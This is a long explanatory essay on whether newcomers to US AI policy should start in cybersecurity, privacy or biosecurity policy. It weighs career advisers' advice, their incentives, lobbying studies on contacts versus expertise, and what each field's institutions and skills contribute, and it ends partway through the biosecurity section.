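# Entering US AI policy through cybersecurity, privacy or biosecurity policy

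## What the advice says and who gives it

AI policy is the work of making, carrying out or trying to influence government decisions about artificial intelligence. Few entry-level policy jobs in Washington focus on it, so newcomers often have to decide whether to hold out for one. The alternative is to take a job now in cybersecurity policy (protecting computer systems and networks), privacy policy (what companies and agencies may do with personal data) or biosecurity policy (preventing pandemics and the misuse of biology), and try to move to AI later.

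Cybersecurity, privacy and biosecurity are *adjacent fields*, meaning technology policy fields other than AI that share institutions, laws or skills with it. The *adjacent route* is starting in one of these fields with the aim of moving into AI policy. *Direct entry* is starting in a job or fellowship focused on AI. The case for the adjacent route rests almost entirely on advice from practitioners and career organisations. None of these advisers compares the later careers of people who took the adjacent route with those of people who entered directly, so how much weight their advice deserves depends a good deal on who they are and what they want.

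### Where the jobs are

Congress writes federal law and sets an annual budget of about $6 trillion. Most of its staff work in the personal office of a single senator or representative. Committee staff are more specialised and often have more say over the text of bills. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours writes in its guide *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025, since updated) that most congressional jobs require few formal credentials, and that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

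Each staffer has an *issue portfolio*, the set of subjects that the office assigns to them. AI is rarely the only subject in it. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is …* (Irwin, October 2026) reported that apparently no House member directly employed a staffer who worked only on AI, though Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire one. Moran said that in every other office, whoever handles AI also handles several other subjects. Applicants to those offices can only partly choose between AI and non-AI work, because the office decides whether the portfolio includes AI.

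The White House has around 2,000 staff, who set priorities for the rest of the executive branch, but few people start there. Federal departments and agencies employ far more people and turn laws and presidential orders into working rules. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. Agency hiring is slow, and many posts involving national security require a clearance, which can take more than a year to get.

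Think tanks research policy ideas and promote them to officials, while advocacy groups focus more on lobbying. Neither has formal power, though many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks. State governments are generally easier to enter than federal ones, and some have moved faster on AI. California and New York, for example, both have laws on the developers of the most advanced models. A newcomer can also enter through a *policy fellowship*, which is a funded, fixed-term placement in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, usually with training. A fellowship can let the applicant skip much of the ordinary hiring process, especially in agencies.

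### Three versions of the advice

Advisers judge early jobs by the *career capital* they build, meaning the knowledge, skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get and do well. They also expect people to *pivot*, or move between issue areas, institutions or types of work. They therefore advise people not to wait for an AI job. This advice has a strong, a moderate and a narrow version.

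The strong version of the advice is that newcomers should take any policy job, because getting into the profession at all is the hard part. The moderate version is that they should compare offers for a first job by the career capital each would build, rather than insist on AI, and that a good post outside AI may be better than a weak one in it. The narrow version adds that the first job should be in a field that overlaps with AI.

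Suppose a graduate has three offers: a House office where they would cover agriculture and veterans' affairs, a respected Senate committee that works on tax, and a small think tank that works on biosecurity. Under the strong version of the advice, the graduate can accept whichever offer arrives first. The moderate version probably favours the Senate committee, and the narrow version favours the think tank. Only the narrow version gives any reason to prefer cybersecurity, privacy or biosecurity to tax or farm policy. Besides the general advice to get into policy, the case for the adjacent route therefore needs a reason to think that something particular to these fields carries over to AI policy.

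### How the wording changed between 2019 and 2026

The oldest of the main texts is 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which the organisation revised in July 2023. For the original, its staff spoke to three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers and AI researchers. In the revised article, 80,000 Hours says a first job can be outside AI, such as non-AI work at the Department of Defense that prepares someone for a later AI role. But it adds that, because AI now attracts more attention, it may help to "build career capital that does directly touch on AI" or on emerging technology more broadly.

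80,000 Hours does not support the strong version of the advice. It advises against entering government through the military, partly because recruits at first spend all their time on work unrelated to AI. It also generally advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where it thinks promotion from the bottom is very difficult. It ranks a policy job at a leading AI company first, ahead of a similarly senior job in Washington, partly because people at these companies are less likely to have to work on less important problems to advance.

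The strong version of the advice comes from unnamed practitioners. About a dozen policy professionals gave talks one summer to an audience drawn largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. One speaker said that getting in is the hardest part of a policy career. The organiser who wrote up the talks concluded that people who want to work in policy should just get started somehow, even in a job with little impact.

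This evidence is thin because nobody recorded the sessions, and the organiser mixed the speakers' remarks with other reading and warned of possible misunderstandings. The speakers had also all succeeded in getting in, and organisers are unlikely to invite people who took the first job they could find and got stuck there. Speakers also qualified the advice by recommending that people finish any graduate degree before joining the executive branch, so as not to start too junior.

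*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* draws on anonymous advice from a larger group, about 20 policy professionals, and its writers had worked on policy in Washington for several years. It also says that a first position need not be perfect. It recommends that most students build general career capital, for example through a congressional internship, because a student who specialises early may not know enough to choose the right topic. Its writers have seen some students succeed by specialising early, but they recommend it only to people with a strong aptitude for research and a lasting interest in one subject.

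80,000 Hours adopted the moderate version outright in November 2025. "Early in your policy career, avoid tunnel vision on AI policy roles," it advises. Its example is a congressional intern who spends much of the day answering phones and cannot specialise in AI. The intern still gains contacts, credentials and a feel for how Congress works, and may advance faster than someone in an AI-focused job that lacks these benefits. 80,000 Hours advises readers to compare jobs by asking whom they would meet, what they would learn, which skills they would develop and how strong a credential the job would be. Closeness to AI counts only as part of what they would learn, which includes the substance of their issue area. 80,000 Hours describes its choice of institutions as a best guess and gives no figures on how people who began outside AI have fared.

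The same guide also gives advice about *policy windows* that is in tension with this. A policy window is a short period when an issue has enough attention for policy to change. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Congress took about six weeks to pass the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. When COVID-19 arrived, long-time biosecurity specialists became trusted advisers almost immediately. 80,000 Hours warns that people who switch to an issue only once its window has opened may be too late, and this applies to someone who has spent the preceding years on an unrelated portfolio. It recommends building expertise early while staying flexible, but advises readers who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to focus on AI sooner.

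The February 2026 newsletter version, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, is blunter: "Focus on career capital rather than specialisation." But its list of things to look for in a first job includes experience with policy tools relevant to AI, such as research funding or export controls. This is partly a return to the narrow version, except that the overlap with AI policy is in the tool instead of the field. For example, someone who has worked on export licences for machine tools already knows much of the procedure behind the rules on AI chips, even though machine tools are not an adjacent field.

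Other advisers put more weight on having a specialty. TechCongress (2025), which runs a fellowship for technologists in Congress, published advice for engineers by a writer who had attended Capitol Hill events during an internship. The writer assumes newcomers will choose a niche, and urges them to read regularly and to write about technology policy early and often.

### Whether anyone recommends these three fields

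None of these advisers tells readers to take a job in cybersecurity, privacy or biosecurity as a way into AI policy. Readers who come away with that plan have reasonably inferred it by combining the advice that a first job need not concern AI with the advice that expertise close to AI is useful.

80,000 Hours offers a little support for cybersecurity in its 2019 article. It lists cybersecurity last among twelve kinds of expertise that might prove valuable, and says it is unsure which of them will matter most. It also mentions a master's degree in cybersecurity as a possibility, usually behind law, security studies, public policy, international relations and machine learning.

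Biosecurity has the more direct endorsement. One of the anonymous speakers gave AI and biosecurity as an example of two subjects people can move between fairly easily. The speaker was describing how well policy skills transfer, and gave no reason to start in biosecurity if the goal is to work on AI.

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* says that students who do want to specialise can look at neglected intersections of AI with biological, cyber or nuclear security, and gives standards for cybersecurity at AI companies as an example of a neglected topic. A student who took up that topic would be working on AI from the start, which is closer to entering AI policy directly than to entering it through an adjacent field.

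Privacy has the weakest backing. It is missing from the twelve kinds of expertise, and the November 2025 guide uses it as an example of how one state's rules can influence the whole country. It is also missing from the subjects that WashU's *Science technology policy*, a university careers page, lists for the website Emerging Tech Policy Careers: AI, biotechnology, cyber, nuclear security and space. This grouping suggests that the people behind the website see AI, biotechnology and cyber policy as parts of one profession, but it is not advice to enter through one part in order to reach another.

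### Who the advisers are

80,000 Hours ranks AI governance among its few top-recommended careers because it believes that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the 2019 article, 80,000 Hours argues that hundreds of people should build expertise in the area, and it offers readers free individual advice and a job board. An organisation with these priorities has reason to send people straight into AI, so its advice is somewhat more credible when it recommends other first jobs. But it values those jobs largely for what they later contribute to AI policy. A privacy specialist who would be content never to move to AI may value them differently.

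Emerging Tech Policy Careers belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and places them in government and think tanks. Horizon recruits for both routes. Its 2027 fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Its Career Accelerator is only for AI policy and, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026), offers up to $100,000 in career development funding per participant. Horizon therefore has no obvious stake in whether a newcomer starts in biosecurity or AI, but it does have a stake in their choosing policy work and applying to its programmes. Emerging Tech Policy Careers' introduction to policy careers invites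 readers to complete an interest form so it can match them with opportunities.

The best evidence for Horizon's results comes from Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge counted more than 50 fellows placed and reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. It still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Horizon also selects its fellows, so their record is weak evidence of an ordinary applicant's odds of moving from one field to another without a fellowship's help.

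80,000 Hours and Horizon are connected, so advice they both give should not count as two independent opinions. 80,000 Hours names Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, as its largest funder, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* identifies Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder. 80,000 Hours also thanks Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, in the notes to its 2019 article, and lists Horizon's website first among the overviews in *Want to upskill in AI policy?* (2026).

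Horizon's funding has drawn criticism in Washington too. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy's initial grant was $2.9 million. It quotes Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, who sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to the host office. By then it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The dispute is about influence over policy, so Horizon's career advice could be sound whichever side is right. It matters to applicants because some people in Washington will see the fellowship as a sign of allegiance as well as a credential.

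## How a first policy job can lead to an AI role

All three versions of the advice assume that a first policy job makes a later AI job easier to get. A newcomer finds a job, learns how policymaking works, wins over colleagues who will vouch for them, takes on some AI work, and then moves to a post that is mainly about AI. Advisers say plenty about the first three steps but much less about the last two, even though those turn a policy career into an AI policy career.

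### From the first job to AI work

Finding the job depends partly on meeting people. Someone trying to enter a new policy area in Washington may well need 20 to 30 informal conversations, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. Campaign work is another way to get a job, because winning candidates need to hire staff.

In a first policy job, a newcomer learns which office handles what, whom to call and what is politically possible, and much of this applies to any subject. Few bills pass on their own, as 80,000 Hours notes, so staffers try to attach proposals to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Someone who has added a veterans' provision to the defence bill could use the same procedure for a provision on AI.

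In a first policy job, colleagues find out whether a newcomer writes clearly, meets deadlines and keeps confidences. A CV is poor evidence of any of these, so a former supervisor's opinion can matter a lot to the next employer.

Getting AI work depends more on luck. A staffer may take on the subject when a colleague leaves, or when their boss joins a committee that deals with it. They can also ask for it, or comment on other people's drafts and join working groups until colleagues begin to consult them. Once they have some AI work to show, they can apply for a specialist AI post. 80,000 Hours describes a common path from the personal office of a member of Congress who is active on AI to a committee staff. But in an office where nobody cares about AI, a staffer could do well at everything else and still have no AI work to show.

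### Comparing two first jobs

80,000 Hours suggests four questions for judging a job's career capital, covering contacts, learning, skills and credentials. Learning includes how policymaking happens and how people in Washington talk and think. The relevant skills are those many policy employers value, such as clear writing, research and project management, preferably developed with feedback. A credential's strength depends on the employer's reputation, how competitive the job was, and what work the person can show afterwards.

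Take two junior jobs. One is in a House member's office, covering telecoms, privacy and veterans' affairs. The other is as a research assistant at a small, new think tank that works only on AI. The likely answers look like this:

| Question | House office | AI think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Whom will I meet? | Staff in other offices and on committees, lobbyists and advocates, across many subjects | AI policy researchers and the officials they brief |
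| What will I learn? | How Congress works from the inside, and a little about several subjects | A lot about AI policy, and less about how officials reach decisions |
| What skills will I develop? | Writing short memos, running meetings and handling several urgent tasks with little guidance | Research and longer writing, with feedback if the supervisor is good |
| How strong a credential is this? | Respected across Washington, but tied to one party | Published work on AI, from an employer that few people outside technology policy know |

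The House job probably builds more career capital. 80,000 Hours thinks three years as a congressional staffer often signals deeper practical knowledge than three years at a think tank, and warns that some AI credentials carry less weight outside technology policy. But the think tank could be the better choice if the House job is mostly answering constituents' letters, or if the think tank's director is about to join the administration, since junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government.

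The four questions do not cover how likely each job is to lead to AI work. An applicant can get some idea by asking where the last few people in each job went next. Party also matters, because congressional staff almost always work for one party and rarely switch. The House job could therefore close off some AI posts while opening others.

### Changing one thing at a time

People who pivot in policy work usually keep one specialisation while changing others, according to Emerging Tech Policy Careers' guide on testing one's fit for policy work. They may specialise in an institution, such as Congress; a type of work, such as research; a policy area, such as biosecurity; a government lever, such as export controls; or a particular workplace. The specialisation they keep gives the new employer a reason to hire them.

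Suppose the graduate with three offers takes the one from the biosecurity think tank. After two years of research on laboratory safety, they move to a House office to cover health and science. The institution and the type of work change, but the office wants someone who knows biosecurity. A year later the colleague who covers technology leaves, and the graduate asks to take over AI. They spend 18 months on it, drafting an amendment on testing AI models for biological risks and getting to know the staff of the House Science Committee, which oversees the federal standards agency. The committee then hires them to work on AI. This second move changes their workplace, but they stay in Congress, do the same type of work and already cover AI.

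If the graduate had applied to the committee straight from the think tank, the committee would have had to trust that they understood AI and could do legislative work. Making two moves avoids that problem but takes four and a half years.

The graduate changed subjects between the two moves, without a vacancy or an application. This is much easier in Congress than in a federal agency, because many junior congressional staffers have what 80,000 Hours calls "mile-wide" portfolios. A chief of staff can add AI to one at any time, but a staffer who covers eight subjects may have little time for it.

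Agencies are large and specialised, so a junior official who works on, say, hospital data security may have to apply for a different post to change subject, and the hiring criteria are strict and sometimes idiosyncratic. Temporary assignments to other offices, known as details, can broaden a narrow job.

Promotion in agencies is also slow, which is why 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step. It makes exceptions for people with a lot of relevant career capital from outside government and for civil servants who are already fairly senior. The first exception would cover an experienced security engineer who can join an agency at a high grade, but not a new graduate. A junior post in an agency's AI office is harder to judge, because it requires no later move into AI but promotion may be just as slow.

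### Whether contacts matter more than knowledge

Practitioners often say that contacts matter more than subject knowledge in Washington. Economists have tested a version of this claim on lobbyists, because federal law requires lobbyists to disclose what clients pay.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional staffers changed when the politician they had worked for left office. The departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about policy, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost connection. Revenue fell by 24% for lobbyists who had worked for a senator. In a column on an earlier version of the work, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *“Revolving door” lobbyists*, put the average loss at $177,000 a year and found that it lasted for at least three years. Revenue dropped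 abruptly at the departure, which does not fit another explanation they considered, that weaker staffers had worked for politicians already in gradual decline.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) directly compared connections with expertise, using data on about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

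They then looked at what outside lobbying firms charged for the work in each disclosure report. Prices were 8–10% higher when the team included someone with a relevant connection, and 3–5% higher when it included a relevant specialist. On an average report of $63,200, a connection was associated with roughly $5,000 to $6,300 more, and a specialist with $1,900 to $3,200 more. When they estimated how much each lobbyist individually added to the price, specialists earned no premium.

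Bertrand and colleagues also found that when a politician changed committees, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up the new committee's issues. The overlap in new issues was between 17% and 77% higher for connected pairs of lobbyists and politicians, depending on what the economists controlled for. This is the closest thing to statistical evidence that contacts can bring someone work in a new field. A staffer whose boss joins the Senate Commerce Committee might similarly start working on AI. But the new subject depended on where the politician moved, so a lobbyist whose contact joined a defence committee would be more likely to end up working on defence.

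When lobbying spending on an issue rose, more lobbyists took it up, most of the new arrivals were non-specialists, and specialists' average revenue did not rise. If AI policy works the same way, well-connected people can move into it late, whether they come from cybersecurity and privacy or from tax and farm policy. This is in tension with 80,000 Hours' warning that people who switch after a policy window has opened may be too late. Both could be true if clients will hire lobbyists who are new to a subject but officials in a crisis want advice from someone who has studied it for years.

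There is some evidence that knowledge matters too. Politicians were mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but lobbyists from the opposing party made up about 26% of their specialist contacts, compared with about 17% of their non-specialist ones. This suggests that politicians will cross party lines for expertise.

Both studies are about ties to politicians, whereas a junior staffer mostly gets to know other staffers. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections* comes closer to that situation. For each staffer who became a lobbyist, McCrain counted the past colleagues from any congressional office who still worked in Congress during the staffer's first year of lobbying. Having 128 such ties rather than 70 predicted $155,000 more revenue in a year. McCrain controlled for job title and for whether the person had worked in the House or the Senate, but people with more ties may differ in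 other ways, such as being more sociable or better at their jobs.

These results apply only loosely to junior AI staff. Lobbyists sell access to politicians, so contacts are part of the product, and the studies measure revenue, not the chance of being hired. The measure of expertise is how concentrated someone's work is, which is little guide to how much they know. Technical knowledge of AI may also be scarcer in Washington than knowledge of the average lobbying issue. 80,000 Hours writes that work showing real familiarity with AI is "often more valuable than a generic policy background", which is a reason against starting outside the field.

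Time in Congress doesn't have much value in itself either. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists earned no premium for past work as an aide once the analysis accounted for their connections and other parts of their background. They also checked the pairs of former staffers and bosses studied by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues. In about 60% of the pairs, they found no donation from the lobbyist to the old boss, and those pairs had less overlap in the issues they worked on. One explanation they offer is that the relationships had lapsed. The practical lesson for someone planning to move to AI is to keep in touch with former colleagues.

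### How close the first field must be

The lobbying research supports building contacts, but a contact's value depended on who the person was, what they worked on and whether they were still in office. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* reports that losing a former boss had a larger effect when the boss had sat on one of the committees that control taxes and spending.

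80,000 Hours makes a similar argument using the career of Jason Matheny, who led the US intelligence agencies' research funder before founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank known for its work on AI. It argues that Matheny could found CSET because he already had a network in national security and emerging technology. A job in management consulting, a common choice for ambitious graduates who want to keep their options open, would not have given him that network.

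Matheny was already senior when he founded CSET, and one success cannot show how often the approach works. But his example suggests that a field's closeness to AI policy is better judged by whether the people someone meets in a first job there are likely to work on AI later than by whether the two fields sound alike. National security is close by this measure because its officials became some of the main users of AI policy research.

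The same test applies within Congress. 80,000 Hours lists the committees most likely to deal with AI, including those for commerce, science, the judiciary, the armed services, intelligence and appropriations. By that test, a job on one of these committees that doesn't involve AI may be closer to AI policy than a job on technology in an office with no influence over it. Each of the three adjacent fields overlaps with AI policy in different ways, through both the people involved and the issues they work on.

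The choice of employer may also matter more than the choice of field. Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argue that people should train in ordinary institutions first. An established committee or think tank has experienced managers and settled procedures, and its staff disagree with one another about AI. A young AI organisation may have few people with time to teach a beginner, and most of the beginner's contacts there may already know each other. But some AI employers are well run too, and this argument gives no reason to prefer biosecurity or privacy to AI when the employers are equally good.

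### People who never moved

Most accounts of how a first job led to an AI role come from people who got one. Suppose 100 people enter cybersecurity policy hoping to move to AI, and ten succeed. A panel on careers in AI policy could include all ten, and each could truthfully say that starting in cybersecurity had worked, but the audience would hear nothing from the other 90. To estimate the odds of making the move, someone would have to follow everyone who started, and none of the advisers has done so.

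The practitioners' summer talks have this problem and a second one. The write-up lists seven example careers, with moves such as from a think tank to the executive branch and from Congress to a lobbying nonprofit. These examples show that people often change institutions, but they don't include whether anyone changed policy field, so they are little help in estimating how often people move from an adjacent field to AI.

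Some of the people missing from these stories will have stayed in biosecurity or privacy because they found they liked it. Others will have left policy or never got an AI assignment. Many congressional staffers become lobbyists. LegiStorm's *Revolving door in Congress* (2026) counted 866 members and staffers who made that move in 2025, a record and 60% more than in 2024.

Contacts may make staffers more likely to leave for lobbying. Draca (2012) points out in *The revolving door* that a connection to a powerful senator loses its value when the senator leaves, which gives staffers a reason to become lobbyists while their boss is still in office. A staffer who has spent several years building a network to move to AI may therefore get a better-paid offer from a lobbying firm first.

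## What carries over from cybersecurity, privacy and biosecurity

Of the three fields, cybersecurity has the most in common with policy on advanced AI, and in 2026 the two partly merged. Several of the offices that make AI policy also work on biosecurity, and a central question in both fields is whether AI models help people make biological weapons. Many people in privacy already work on AI, but mostly by helping companies comply with the law.

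Some knowledge is useful in all three fields and in AI policy. In an April 2026 guide to technology policy careers, Parsons, a Canadian privacy and cybersecurity specialist, writes that most people in technology policy come to understand a range of topics, including encryption, computer networks, how AI systems work, the main laws in their own country and how other countries regulate technology. Parsons thinks people rarely need to master all of this, but they need to know enough to judge a claim and to notice when they need an expert.

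Parsons gives the example of studying police licence-plate cameras with colleagues. They first asked how the software worked and what would follow if it read only 80–90% of plates correctly. At that rate, a camera that scans 1,000 cars misreads 100 to 200 of them. They concluded that the police had misjudged the cameras' effect on privacy. Someone who has learned to check a camera vendor's claims this way could also check an AI company's claims about a model, once they know how developers test models.

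### Cybersecurity

Much federal cybersecurity policy comes from offices that also work on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing cybersecurity and AI risks, and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect systems such as power grids and water supplies. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

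R Street's *Key Cybersecurity and AI Policy Priorities for Trump's Second Administration* (2025) shows how readily these offices are given AI work. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets and limited regulation, wanted NIST and CISA to define what researchers may do when they develop AI for security, and to set standards for protecting training data. It also suggested that Congress let the National Cyber Director's office bring independent regulators together to settle conflicting cybersecurity rules. A staffer who had worked on that problem would recognise it in AI policy, where states and federal agencies also write overlapping rules.

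Several of the field's standard practices carry over too. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In red-teaming, specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, and AI developers now do this to their own models. Rules on reporting cyber incidents have to specify what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it and who may see the report, and any AI reporting law must do the same. A 2022 federal law, for example, directs CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

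A newcomer from cybersecurity would still have a lot to learn. Engineers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and patch it, but a model's harmful behaviour usually has no such location, and retraining may only partly remove it. The newcomer would also need to know how developers train and evaluate models, and how the supply of advanced chips affects who can build them.

#### How far the fields merged in 2026

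In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This resembled vulnerability disclosure, in that it gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped to discover them in practice.

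In December, a dispute arose over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The New York Times reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

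Security specialists have argued for decades about when to publish a weakness and whom to tell first, so they can contribute to debates like this one with little retraining. One practitioner in the summer talks said that even world experts in a technical subject seldom use their expertise in government, but named cryptography as a possible exception. Still, senior people made the decisions in both of these cases, and a junior cyber staffer might have had no part in them.

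California offers more for someone starting a career. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 53, requires some developers of advanced AI to disclose their safety frameworks and report certain safety incidents (Escalon Times, *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*). The incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. In August 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an AI cyber defence programme within the centre. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025) describes a bill that would require the centre to write a guide to sharing information about AI security threats.

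In summer 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a job in Sacramento for a "Cyber Policy and Strategy Planner" who would analyse AI safety incident reports, draft policies and reports to the legislature, and support cybersecurity planning. The board's AI-generated summary doesn't name the employer, but the duties fit the Office of Emergency Services. The job would involve AI policy from the first day, but an applicant who searched only for "AI policy" might miss it because of its cybersecurity title. CCST's *AI Science Advisor to California Governor's Office of Emergency Services*, a listing for a job at the same office, calls for much more experience and for someone whom leaders in industry, universities and government already trust.

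#### Careers and hiring

Ben Buchanan moved from cybersecurity to AI policy. He wrote two books on cybersecurity as an academic, led a project on cybersecurity and AI at CSET, and later became a White House special adviser on AI under President Biden. By then he had a doctorate and a reputation as a scholar, so his career is a poor guide to what a junior staffer can expect.

Emmy Ly, the former security engineer who wrote TechCongress' advice, is closer to that situation. Ly had held early policy jobs in the executive and judicial branches and worked on cybersecurity and AI policy with nonprofits before joining TechCongress as a communications intern in autumn 2025. Ly thinks choosing a niche early gives newcomers a base for adding other subjects later. But Ly moved from engineering into communications and had already studied AI policy, so the account doesn't show that a cybersecurity job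 leads to an AI one.

Federal jobs have become harder to get. A freeze kept agencies from filling most vacant civilian posts for much of 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. Cuts on this scale leave fewer junior posts, and newcomers must compete with experienced officials for the remaining jobs. States, think tanks and companies may therefore be better places to start, but many of the company jobs are technical. Most of the openings that the Opportunities Board showed beside the Sacramento job were for engineers.

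### Privacy

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so much of privacy policy comes from state legislatures and from enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has used this power on AI. In 2021, for example, it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. State attorneys general have similar powers. *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a $220 million settlement between General Motors and 36 attorneys general over the collection and sharing of drivers' data.

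These institutions also deal with AI, and a privacy specialist would know how they investigate a company and what remedies they can demand. Experience with state privacy bills is also useful, because many of the same legislators and lobbyists work on state AI bills.

Writing impact assessments is the skill that transfers most directly. In a privacy impact assessment, a company describes how it plans to use personal data in a new way, identifies who might be harmed and records how it will reduce the risk. The *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says that organisations commonly add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. IAPP sells training and certificates in both privacy and AI, so it gains when privacy workers take on AI.

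Rules on automated decisions overlap even more. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on using automated systems for significant decisions, such as whom to hire. From January 2027, businesses covered by the rules must tell people about these systems and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A November 2026 IAPP article argues that privacy law, rather than AI law, will govern AI agents. If that is right, some privacy specialists will work on AI without changing jobs.

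#### How many privacy professionals work on AI

Many privacy professionals already work on AI governance. In an IAPP survey reported in Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues' *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), 55% of privacy professionals worked in teams with responsibility for AI governance. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had taken it on. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025) gives results from a separate question about which parts of an organisation had been or would be given extra responsibility for AI. Privacy came first at 57%, followed by legal teams at 55% and security teams at 53%.

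A newer and larger survey may put the share lower. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025 for *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, gives the share working on AI governance as 36% in its *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The 55% counts everyone whose team has AI duties, even those who do no AI work themselves, which could explain much of the gap. IAPP's respondents choose to take part and come from many countries, so neither figure describes privacy policy staff in Washington.

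#### Compliance work and frontier AI policy

"AI governance" usually means something different in a company than in Washington. *AI Governance Skills Framework* (Casovan, September 2026) uses the term for the jobs of people who make sure that an organisation adopts AI safely and responsibly. A typical task might be checking whether a bank's loan software discriminates. People who work on frontier AI policy, which covers the most advanced models, ask what the developers of those models must test, disclose or not do.

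The laws also differ. In *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the first wave of frontier AI laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, as focused on the model itself, with thresholds based on the computing power used to train it. The latest proposals would regulate how fast companies develop AI. Privacy specialists learn little about either from their work, because privacy law mostly concerns what happens to people's data and what organisations decide about them. To work on frontier policy, they would have to learn about computing thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and national security.

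Pay may also keep people in corporate work. Kanthasamy and Jones found a median salary of $169,700 among respondents who worked on both privacy and AI governance, compared with $123,000 for privacy alone and $151,800 for AI governance alone. People who do both may simply be more senior. But someone who gains AI experience in a company's privacy team may have to take a large pay cut for a junior job in Congress.

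Marc Rotenberg moved from privacy to AI policy while staying in public advocacy. Rotenberg led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, for about 25 years before founding the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Like Buchanan, Rotenberg was already well established by then, and most newcomers could not found an organisation.

Corporate hiring looks weak. ISACA (2026), a professional association for technology risk and security workers, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five, and about half of respondents expected budget cuts. *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026), by the recruiter Barclay Simpson, reported growth in AI governance in 2025 while privacy pay stayed flat. In IAPP's *Digital Risk Index 2026* (2026), 20% of nearly 600 respondents put a lack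 of money for governance staff and tools among their top three risks.

There is less evidence on policy jobs, but the FTC has shrunk too. Its chairman told Congress in May 2025 that the agency planned to reduce its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. State attorneys general and legislatures may offer better job prospects, since they are writing and enforcing many of the new rules.

### Biosecurity

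Biosecurity and AI policy overlap most often in the White House and in departments concerned with security or science. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *US Federal Agency Profiles*, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, cover both subjects for the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The profiles of the main health agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, have sections on biosecurity but none on AI. A biosecurity job at the Commerce Department may therefore be closer to AI policy than one at the CDC, even if the CDC job involves more biology.

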